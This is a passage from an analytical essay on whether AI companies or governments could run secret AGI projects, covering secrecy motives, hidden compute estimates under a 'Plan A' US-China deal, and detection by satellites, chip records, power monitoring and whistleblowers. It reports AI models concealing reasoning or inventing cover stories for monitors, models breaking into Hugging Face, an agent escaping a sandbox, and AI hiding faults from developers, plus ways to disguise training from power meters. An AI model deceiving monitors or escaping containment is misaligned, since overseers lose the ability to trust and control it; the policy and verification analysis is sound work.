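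Kokotajlo expects that at first only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know that AGI existed. The leaders would then prolong the secrecy while they used the system to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals who might race harder, and enemies who might get the project shut down. He thinks they would tell the White House even if their motives were entirely selfish, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, whereas one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

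The essay on secret intelligence explosions adds commercial motives for keeping a model internal. A company whose best model is mainly useful for AI research has less reason to sell it to millions of people. It may also worry that the government will nationalize the project, or that a thief who copied the model could use it to catch up. The essay still calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

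Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be unsafe because only a few dozen people would judge whether the AI could be trusted. He expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few faults that the AI would try to hide from them. Any one of these could be catastrophic once the AI had enough ability and access. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

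He thinks it would be unethical because of the power it would give that group. Its members could order an obedient AI to help them take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might hold on to power because they feared prosecution for risks they had taken. This second argument would still apply even if the AI worked exactly as its makers intended, so better safety techniques would not address it.

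Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race and help the least careful competitor win. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and his case for openness depends mainly on this claim. In the racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors, news about capabilities is harmful when it leads teams to give up precautions. Publicity can do little more harm of this kind if teams have already given up nearly all their precautions, but Kokotajlo's earlier view may have been right if they are still fairly careful.

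He does not want companies to publish their models' weights, which terrorists could use. He proposes that companies report how well their internal models perform once the models pass agreed scores, publish their reasons for thinking the models are safe, and let employees criticize those reasons in public. He also proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety questions.

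### Whether a company could keep the secret

One objection is that a company needs customers, who provide money and whose use of a model may provide the experience it needs to improve. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* takes $10 billion to $100 billion as a plausible cost and compares it with large private projects, such as the Channel Tunnel at $21 billion in current prices and the Gorgon gas project in Australia at $54 billion. A company could also keep selling weaker models while reserving the best for itself, which is roughly what happened in 2026. Investors will also pay billions for research they have barely seen, as they did with SSI, though its $8 billion is below the essay's range.

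The need for experience is a harder problem for secret development. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a superintelligence more as an extremely fast learner than as a finished expert, one that would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system could not learn most jobs while hidden in a laboratory. Kokotajlo concedes in a footnote that secrecy might fail if AGI required training on millions of conversations with customers, though he does not expect it to.

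Leaks are another obstacle to secret development. According to *Claude Mythos* (alexcloudstar, 2026), an accidental data leak revealed the model nine days before Anthropic confirmed it. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for less than five weeks. Mills's two dozen sources also show how much employees are willing to tell a reporter.

According to the essay, AI workers might replace most of the people who could leak. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI systems, which cannot leave the building and whose memories the company can erase. Other systems could watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing. People might not believe an employee who spoke out, because they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. One commenter suggested that a company could spread false leaks to make the public stop listening. Another thought that a whistleblower would need proof,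 such as internal papers or records of the model doing research by itself.

This answer is weakest in assuming that the AI workers would be under control. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that conceal their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. In 2026, unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such systems could draw attention to a company that relied on them to keep a secret.

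Foreign spies might discover the project too. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies believe China has probably penetrated them already and could take what it really wanted. This account is secondhand, but if it is right, a secret AI project might stay hidden from the public and its elected representatives while China followed its progress. The Manhattan Project was similarly kept secret from most of Congress, but the Soviet Union found out about it. Kokotajlo concludes that publishing safety arguments and test results would give China little that it did not already know.

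Finally, although an enormous data center is hard to hide, it looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or running AI researchers. Companies would also finish most of the construction before an intelligence explosion began, so there might be no new building work to notice. An analyst could try to compare a company's total compute with the amount its public models need. According to the essay, this would be very difficult because outsiders would have to know how much compute each model uses and how heavily customers use it.

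These objections are much weaker against a company that hides only how good its best model is than against one that hides its existence.

### The case for holding models back

There are good reasons to withhold some models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could, on its own, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Criminals could have used this ability, so Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners who would use it for defense. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts several models that companies released only to selected organizations in the first five months of 2026.

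Restricted access of this kind reduces misuse without much secrecy. Anthropic disclosed the model's existence, described its dangerous abilities and let outside groups, including government organizations, test it. A company that kept the model secret would get the same protection against criminals, but nobody outside the company could check its judgment.

Withholding a model protects less against the danger that it will act against its developer's wishes, since it can do that during training or internal use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI went further in September 2026, pausing both training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.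 On November 30 they proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and raise them only when safeguards are good enough. They did not say who would check that developers complied. The limits would have to cover internal models, because otherwise a company could exceed them by not releasing its models.

There is also a safety argument for releasing models early. Patel compared AI to aircraft and the Linux operating system, which he thinks became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. The comparison works best for failures that people can survive and learn from, and is less reassuring for a model that can break into other companies' computers. For such a model, a limited release to defenders may be a reasonable compromise.

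### How steady progress can look sudden

The author of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects AI to improve fairly continuously inside companies while appearing to jump from outside. The public sees only the models that companies release, so each release shows all the progress since the previous one at once. If some measure of ability doubles at a regular rate, the jump that outsiders see is

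jump = 2<sup>months between releases ÷ months per doubling</sup>

| Ability doubles every | Release every 3 months | Release every 6 months | Release every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The jumps in ability between public releases can grow in two ways. A company can release models less often, or it can keep to its old schedule while its research speeds up. In the second case, the jumps grow even if nobody decides to hide anything. As an illustration, if ability came to double every three months, a six-month delay that once concealed a modest improvement would conceal a fourfold one.

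One commenter on the essay doubted that the outside world would experience this as a real break. Further gains in intelligence may add less and less usefulness, and cheaper models can do much of the work of expensive ones. Companies can also reveal progress without releasing a model, as they did with their mathematical proofs in 2026. SSI neither releases models nor reveals its progress, so its first release could come as a surprise even if its research had advanced steadily for years.

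The delay matters most if an intelligence explosion is short. The essay considers one that lasts only a few months, while Kokotajlo guesses that the ordinary delay before an announcement is three to nine months. If both are roughly right, a company could go through the entire explosion before it would normally announce the model that started it.

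## What a secret project would need

Unlike a company, a state can order a utility to connect a site, classify the research and imprison people who talk about it. But it also has to hide from foreign intelligence agencies. The hardest secret project to rule out is probably one that a government continues after promising a rival that it will hold back.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development and keep almost all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government fears that the other will hide some chips, so the team estimated how many a cheating government could hide and how much it could do with them.

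### Chips

Compute is the most important ingredient in AI development, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), and it is hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. Scott Alexander, who helped with the Plan A scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could trace most of the rest through the sales records of the few companies that make AI chips. He says they could find 98.5 percent, which would leave 1.5 percent hidden in the worst case.

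The Plan A team estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal, according to a reader who quotes the range in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a median of roughly 0.5 percent and suggests that an American project could probably hide a similar amount, though the team has studied that case less closely.

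The range assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. "Hidden" means that the United States has no unambiguous evidence of cheating, though it might still be suspicious. Because the range is an 80 percent interval, there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it, so Alexander's worst case is not a firm upper limit.

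The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The team's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that stock is 200,000 to 2.8 million, and its median of 0.5 percent is 1 million. In the branch where China cheats, its project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent, which is half the median. The reader who quotes the range gives the median as 1.5 million, which would be 0.5 percent of a world stock of 300 million and presumably refers to a later date. The project in the story is smaller than either median figure.

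For comparison, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If each chip equaled one H100, smugglers would need about three and a half years at that median rate to collect 500,000. Smuggled chips may also end up in ordinary commercial data centers, where inspectors could find them after a deal. A state that wanted a large hidden stock would probably also have to divert chips it had made or bought legally.

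The number of chips a secret project needs depends on how many everyone else has. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 3 percent of the world's total in January 2026, but it is only 0.25 percent of the scenario's total three years later, so the number needed to keep up is rising quickly. If governments instead agreed to dismantle most of the world's AI chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 might put its owner ahead.

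### How slowly a hidden project would advance

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, then

slowdown = 6<sup>log<sub>10</sub>(compute gap)</sup>

where the compute gap is the number of times less compute the hidden project has. Replacing the 6 with 3.5 or 8 gives the ends of the interval.

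| Compute gap | Slowdown, low estimate | Slowdown, best guess | Slowdown, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 30 times | 6 times | 14 times | 22 times |
| 100 times | 12 times | 36 times | 64 times |

In a reply to a skeptic under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise be about a year away. The best guess is that the hidden project would need 14 years, until 2044, to do that last year of work. This agrees with Alexander's statement that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

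The margin may be smaller than the best guess suggests. At the low estimate, the project would finish in 2036, four years before the scenario's legal program builds superintelligence. A project with 1.5 million hidden chips instead of 500,000 would have a gap of 10 instead of 30, and it would also finish in 2036 at the best guess. The number of hidden chips could therefore determine whether the deal lasts long enough.

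In its list of further work, the team reports that many members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. The team's published probabilities also vary. The team member who replied to the skeptic gives a covert project about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts, undetected, before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force everyone to respond, at around 20 percent. Both sources consider the deal more likely to fail openly, with a chance of about 50 percent.

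In the scenario, these poor odds are a reason for China not to try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might gain from the deal anyway, because the deal slows the United States, and could run a secret project as a bonus. The project would then not need a good chance of success to be worthwhile. That seems right, although a government would also have to consider how its rival would respond if it found out.

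### Electricity and money

An open national effort could be far larger. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, considered a US government project that pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak, which would be $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could have 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 500 times larger than any run known when they wrote.

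The same assumptions give rough figures for the hidden project in *Plan A*.

| | Open US project (Berg and Ho) | Hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 100 days | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | About 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Electricity | 7.4 gigawatts | About 0.14 gigawatts |
| Money | $122 billion to $244 billion a year | About $22 billion for the hardware, at 2025 prices |

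The hidden project's largest training run would be around nine times bigger than any known in mid-2025, so it could build a very capable system by today's standards. But it would be at a disadvantage because legal projects would have far more compute.

The electricity figure depends on how efficient the chips are and how hard they run. Berg and Ho expected hardware to become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and they assumed that chips would run well below full capacity. If the hidden stock consisted of actual H100s running at full power, it would need more electricity, about 0.7 gigawatts. That is about an eighth of New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Ten sites would need 14 to 70 megawatts each, if the project could train its models across them.

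China could easily supply that much power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, lists electricity, power plants and transformers among the areas where China leads the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that for commercial data centers, how quickly they can get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, because projects often wait for permits and grid connections. A government can move its own site to the front of the queue. Berg and Ho expected Washington to do this for an open project by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it prioritize orders it considers important for national defense.

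Money is even less of an obstacle. Berg and Ho's price for computing power implies a cost of about $45,000 per H100, so 500,000 would cost about $22 billion. They assumed that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power each year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost only about $9 billion by the start of 2029. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put China's expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone at nearly $100 billion. A large state could afford the chips even with the added cost of buildings, staff and security.

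An open project could also bring existing American chips under one organization, which Berg and Ho calculate would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. A government can't do this secretly, because the companies' customers would notice that their services had stopped working.

Neither kind of project can turn money into progress at once. Berg and Ho point out that developers have to run time-consuming experiments at intermediate sizes before they risk a very large training run. They think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They also warn that their estimate might not hold if there were a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. A hidden project that lasted 14 years would eventually have to replace its chips without anyone noticing, even if they worked for much longer than the four years over which Berg and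 Ho write off their value.

### Skilled people

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research. The number depends on whom one counts. The leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff, while all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies together number in the tens of millions.

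A secret project would need only a fraction of the smaller group. Safe Superintelligence Inc. is trying to build superintelligence with about 50 people. A state would have to find people who could do the work and would keep quiet about it for years, perhaps knowing that it broke an international agreement. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this speculative, and it probably applies better to companies and universities than to a state project, whose staff would expect their own government to protect them.

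A secret project needs fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects these systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A smaller staff would also mean fewer people who could leak information about the project.

AI systems need chips, however, and a chip that is running one can't be used to test its ideas. A hidden project could try to save its own chips by using legal, widely available AI systems. *Plan A* has monitors check what people ask those systems to do, and judges that it would be very hard for the project to use them for AI research unnoticed. The project would then have to run its own, probably weaker, systems on its hidden chips. Automation may therefore reduce the number of people a secret project needs but worsen its chip shortage.

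### Algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer build more capable AI with the same chips, and finding them can take little compute. Scher cites Barnett's 2025 study of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

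The usual reply is that researchers also have to find out which ideas keep working in large models. Scher cites practitioners, including the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint at scale. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic advances depends on the size of the training run. Counting innovations can also mislead, because the half that needed little compute may have contributed less than half of the improvement.

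This reply works well against a few researchers with one rack of chips, who could come up with a promising idea but couldn't tell whether it would transform a frontier model. It works less well against a state with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, which could test ideas in training runs larger than any companies had done by mid-2025. Scher acknowledges that it is still unclear how much a shortage of compute slows research overall.

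A completely different kind of algorithm might need much less compute. One reader of the AI Futures Project's list argues that a human brain performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about as many as a single H100. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could then run more than a million brain-like systems, or a smaller number at many times human speed. The brain estimate is very uncertain, but the argument suggests that the hidden project might already have enough hardware and lack only the right software.

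The team member who answered the skeptic thinks such a discovery is unlikely. There have been few sudden improvements in AI design that work with far less compute than the leading projects use, and researchers have long been thinking about brain-like designs without success. This argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker over a 14-year project, especially if millions of AI systems are looking for new designs by then.

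### Security and theft

A secret project needs good security for as long as it lasts, and today's AI companies do not have it. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consulting firm Gladstone AI is even more confident than the security experts Kokotajlo cited that China has penetrated the leading American AI companies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that Gladstone heard about from officials and data center operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a large American technology company's AI data center. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut down a similar site for months.

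An American secret project that relied on these companies would thus start out exposed to the rival it most wanted to keep out. A Chinese project would have an advantage because it could take what others had made. Stealing a model's weights would spare it the cost of the training run. It could also use "distillation", training its own model on the answers of a better one.

The co-author of *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much of the legal projects' progress would reach covert projects under three different rules about openness. The calculation gives equal importance to algorithms and data on one side and trained models on the other:

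share leaked = ½ × share of algorithms and data leaked + ½ × share of model weights leaked

| Rule | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Selected auditors see everything and publish only safety information | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Companies and auditors keep everything secret | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

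The post labels the figures for algorithms and data as the share "defended", but the totals only make sense if those figures are the share that leaks. The AI Futures Project prefers the most open rule in its scenario because it lets outsiders check whether the legal projects are safe, even though that rule also helps a cheater most.

### How the requirement falls over time

The 14-year estimate assumes that the project has to make its own progress. Leaked or published algorithms would shorten the wait, because each improvement would also make the hidden chips more useful. Suppose that training a particular system takes 30 times as much compute as the project has. The project could train it after about five years if published algorithms halved the compute required every year, or after about 15 years if they reduced it by only a fifth each year.

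The legal projects in *Plan A* improve their models mainly by adding chips and deliberately slow the search for better algorithms, because a government can guard a data center but can't stop people from copying a published algorithm. The estimate of more than a decade depends on this policy working. Without it, a hidden project of the same size could reach any given level of ability much sooner, though it might still be well behind the newest legal systems.

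Better chips would help a hidden project less than better algorithms would, because the project would first have to obtain the chips. But they help anyone who can buy them, and Alexander thinks a system that takes a city-sized data center to train today may eventually need no more hardware than a university has. At that point, he argues, governments that did not trust each other could no longer rely on a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects that point to come within a few decades.

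What a secret project would need also depends on when a deal begins. In the scenario, the deal takes effect before AI systems do most AI research. If governments waited until they did, a cheat could copy those systems at the start and would have less left to discover, which would make the same 500,000 chips much more dangerous.

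## How a secret project could be detected

A hidden AI project needs chips, electricity, buildings and people, and outsiders may find traces of any of them. Inspectors may be looking for an undeclared data center or for forbidden work inside a known one. A method that suits one search may be useless for the other.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that states are keeping an agreement. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The technical methods need access to the chips, or chips designed in advance to stop working without authorization, so the methods that rely on people matter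 most against a site that is already hidden. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organizations that have declared themselves, five at the use of declared chips, and three at the spread of dangerous AI systems and knowledge. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs. Data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

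### Satellite images

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the most distinctive part of a data center is usually its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
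| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks unusual. At a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, there is much less to notice.

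The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 megawatts is thin because it comes from one open-source image classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not include data centers that anyone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

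The hidden project in *Plan A* would be above this limit even if it were split among ten sites of 14 to 70 megawatts each. Analysts would still have to distinguish those sites from other large industrial buildings, including somewhere between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centers of more than 10 megawatts. A list of declared data centers would make this much easier.

Infrared images can help identify a working data center because it stays at nearly the same temperature all day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could put ordinary and infrared satellite monitoring in place within a year. It also mentions existing geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind.

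Satellite images work best on sites that analysts already know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed the construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The images could not have shown which chips the building would hold or what they would be used for. Epoch AI, which maps large American data centers, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

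### Chip supply records

Supply records can reveal missing chips even if nobody knows where they went. Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would still work even if small numbers of chips became dangerous, because inspectors would track each chip.

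Chips that companies sold before anyone kept such records are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

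That is about 5 percent of the total, compared with the 1.5 percent that Scott Alexander gave as the worst case under *Plan A*. The two figures are compatible, because Alexander assumes inspectors can read manufacturers' sales records, while Epoch AI relies on public information. The unaccounted-for chips are not necessarily hidden, since many probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into.

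Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Records are also only as reliable as the people who keep them, which is a particular problem when a state makes its own chips.

### Electricity use

A hidden data center might look ordinary from above but still use a large amount of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt in use, and that cooling adds about 60 percent, for a total of 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

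He considers a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that takes about two years, or 6.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. He assumes that each H100 does about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, so the project would need

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 6.4 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 20,000 chips

These would draw about 32 megawatts, which is as much as 26,000 American homes use and about three times the satellite limit. Parshall counts only around fifty US industrial sites that use enough power to hide such a load, all in closely documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking.

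A project could instead divide its chips among many small sites. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. It draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Such a site is easy to find if it has its own electricity meter, because it runs around the clock, while most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a load as steady as an AI site's.

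Utilities already find hidden users of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

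Detection is harder if the hidden chips share a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that someone would notice if they used more than a fifth of its power. By that rule, about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, and somebody would have to visit them to be sure. Inspectors would not need to visit them all, because finding one hidden site would expose the project. If *N* is the number of possible sites and *k* is the number that actually hide chips, the number of random visits that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is approximately

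visits = *N* × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>)

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 131 small sites. The formula then gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years. The last column of the table gives Parshall's estimate for the arrangement hardest on inspectors.

| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year | Inspections per year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
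| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Large projects take the fewest inspections to detect because they have the most sites to find. Small training runs are hard to detect, and better algorithms will make them more capable.

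Detection may also come too late, even if inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding a site within two years. If they spread their visits evenly, they have about a 78 percent chance of finding it in the first year. In the other 22 percent of cases, the project gets at least halfway through its training run before anyone notices.

Whether 95 percent is enough to deter a project depends on what it hopes to gain. In Parshall's simple model, cheating is worthwhile if

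chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government thought the benefit of superintelligence was nine times as great as the harm from the penalty, it would cheat unless it expected at least a 90 percent chance of being caught. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might put the ratio much higher.

Parshall leaves out power generated off the grid. His main estimates also assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building, and that they can trust the data from the grid and the meters. The last assumption is reasonable for his main case, a wealthy private group breaking the law in a country that wants to catch it. It fails if the government is running the secret project, since the government could control the utility's records. Foreign inspectors would then need trustworthy meters of their own. His results are good evidence that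 a company would struggle to hide from its own government, but much weaker evidence about whether one government could hide from another.

### Recognizing training in a known data center

A government or company might also train a forbidden model in a declared data center while claiming to answer customers' questions there. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal the training.

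When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly calculate and then exchange their results. They use more power while calculating, so the data center's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use doesn't follow this regular rhythm when the chips are serving customers. The rhythm's frequency can drift as chips overheat or network links slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues divided each five-minute recording into short overlapping slices and measured how strongly the power varied at different frequencies in each. Their program then searched for a strong rhythm whose frequency changed only gradually from one slice to the next.

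In simulated data, this method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings from data centers that were not running a large training job. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a data center with no large training job would set off about three false alarms daily. To reduce these, the researchers also combined the results over a whole day, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent per data center.

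They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one hid training in a large share of the recordings, reaching 73 percent in its most effective version. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the most effective version also needed 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model, and another version needed 267 percent more. A project already short of chips would thus lose about half of its effective computing power or more.

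These results come from a computer model of a data center, because companies do not publish detailed power measurements of real ones. The researchers measured how much disguise hinders training using a language model with only 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's leading systems. They did not test every possible disguise, and some harmless equipment draws power in a rhythm similar to that of training. The method also detects only training, so it would miss a company that used thousands of AI systems as researchers in a declared data center.

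### Inspections, intelligence and insiders

Inspectors can find evidence inside a building that satellites and meters can't detect, but they first need a reason to choose that building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one. A similar rule for AI might deter some cheating even if it were never used, though a government might hesitate to invoke it on weak evidence.

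Intelligence agencies can supply that evidence without the other side's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, or looking for unusual payments and hiring. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But other countries can't easily check an intelligence claim, especially if the agency won't reveal its source.

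Interviews with scientists and officials may expose inconsistent stories. Scher suggests funding research on lie detection, though he acknowledges that polygraphs are not known to be reliable. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective methods against covert projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter far more than money to someone informing on an authoritarian state.

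The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for its first Gemini models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that the secret survives is then

0.999<sup>people × years</sup>

A secret project with 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of staying secret for the first year and almost no chance of staying secret for 14 years, the time that the hidden project in *Plan A* would need. With 50 people, the chance is 95 percent for the first year and 50 percent for all 14. Automation could bring the number of people closer to 50, but somebody would still have to install and repair the chips. Parshall estimates that even a 16-chip site needs a visit from a technician about once a year.

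### Secret weapons programs of the past

Several governments have kept large weapons programs secret for years, with mixed success.

| Program | How long it stayed hidden | Size | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About three years from the public, but hardly at all from the Soviet Union | About 130,000 people at its peak | Soviet spies; a public announcement in 1945 |
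| Soviet biological weapons | About 16 years after its expansion in 1973 | 30,000 to 60,000 people, by common estimates | An anthrax leak in 1979; defectors from 1989 |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | Two to three years, until 1960 | One large complex | US intelligence |
| Iraq's nuclear program | About nine years, until 1991 | Thousands of people | Inspectors and a defector after the Gulf War |
| South Africa's nuclear bombs | Suspected from 1977, confirmed in 1993 | Six bombs, with a few hundred people working on them | Satellite images of a test site; the government's own admission |

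The Soviet Union got an early clue about the Manhattan Project from a halt in publishing. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later passed on details of the bomb's design. A similar halt would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves.

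An AI project could employ far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, and so offer spies fewer targets. But a successful spy could take much more. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use what Fuchs had told it, and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

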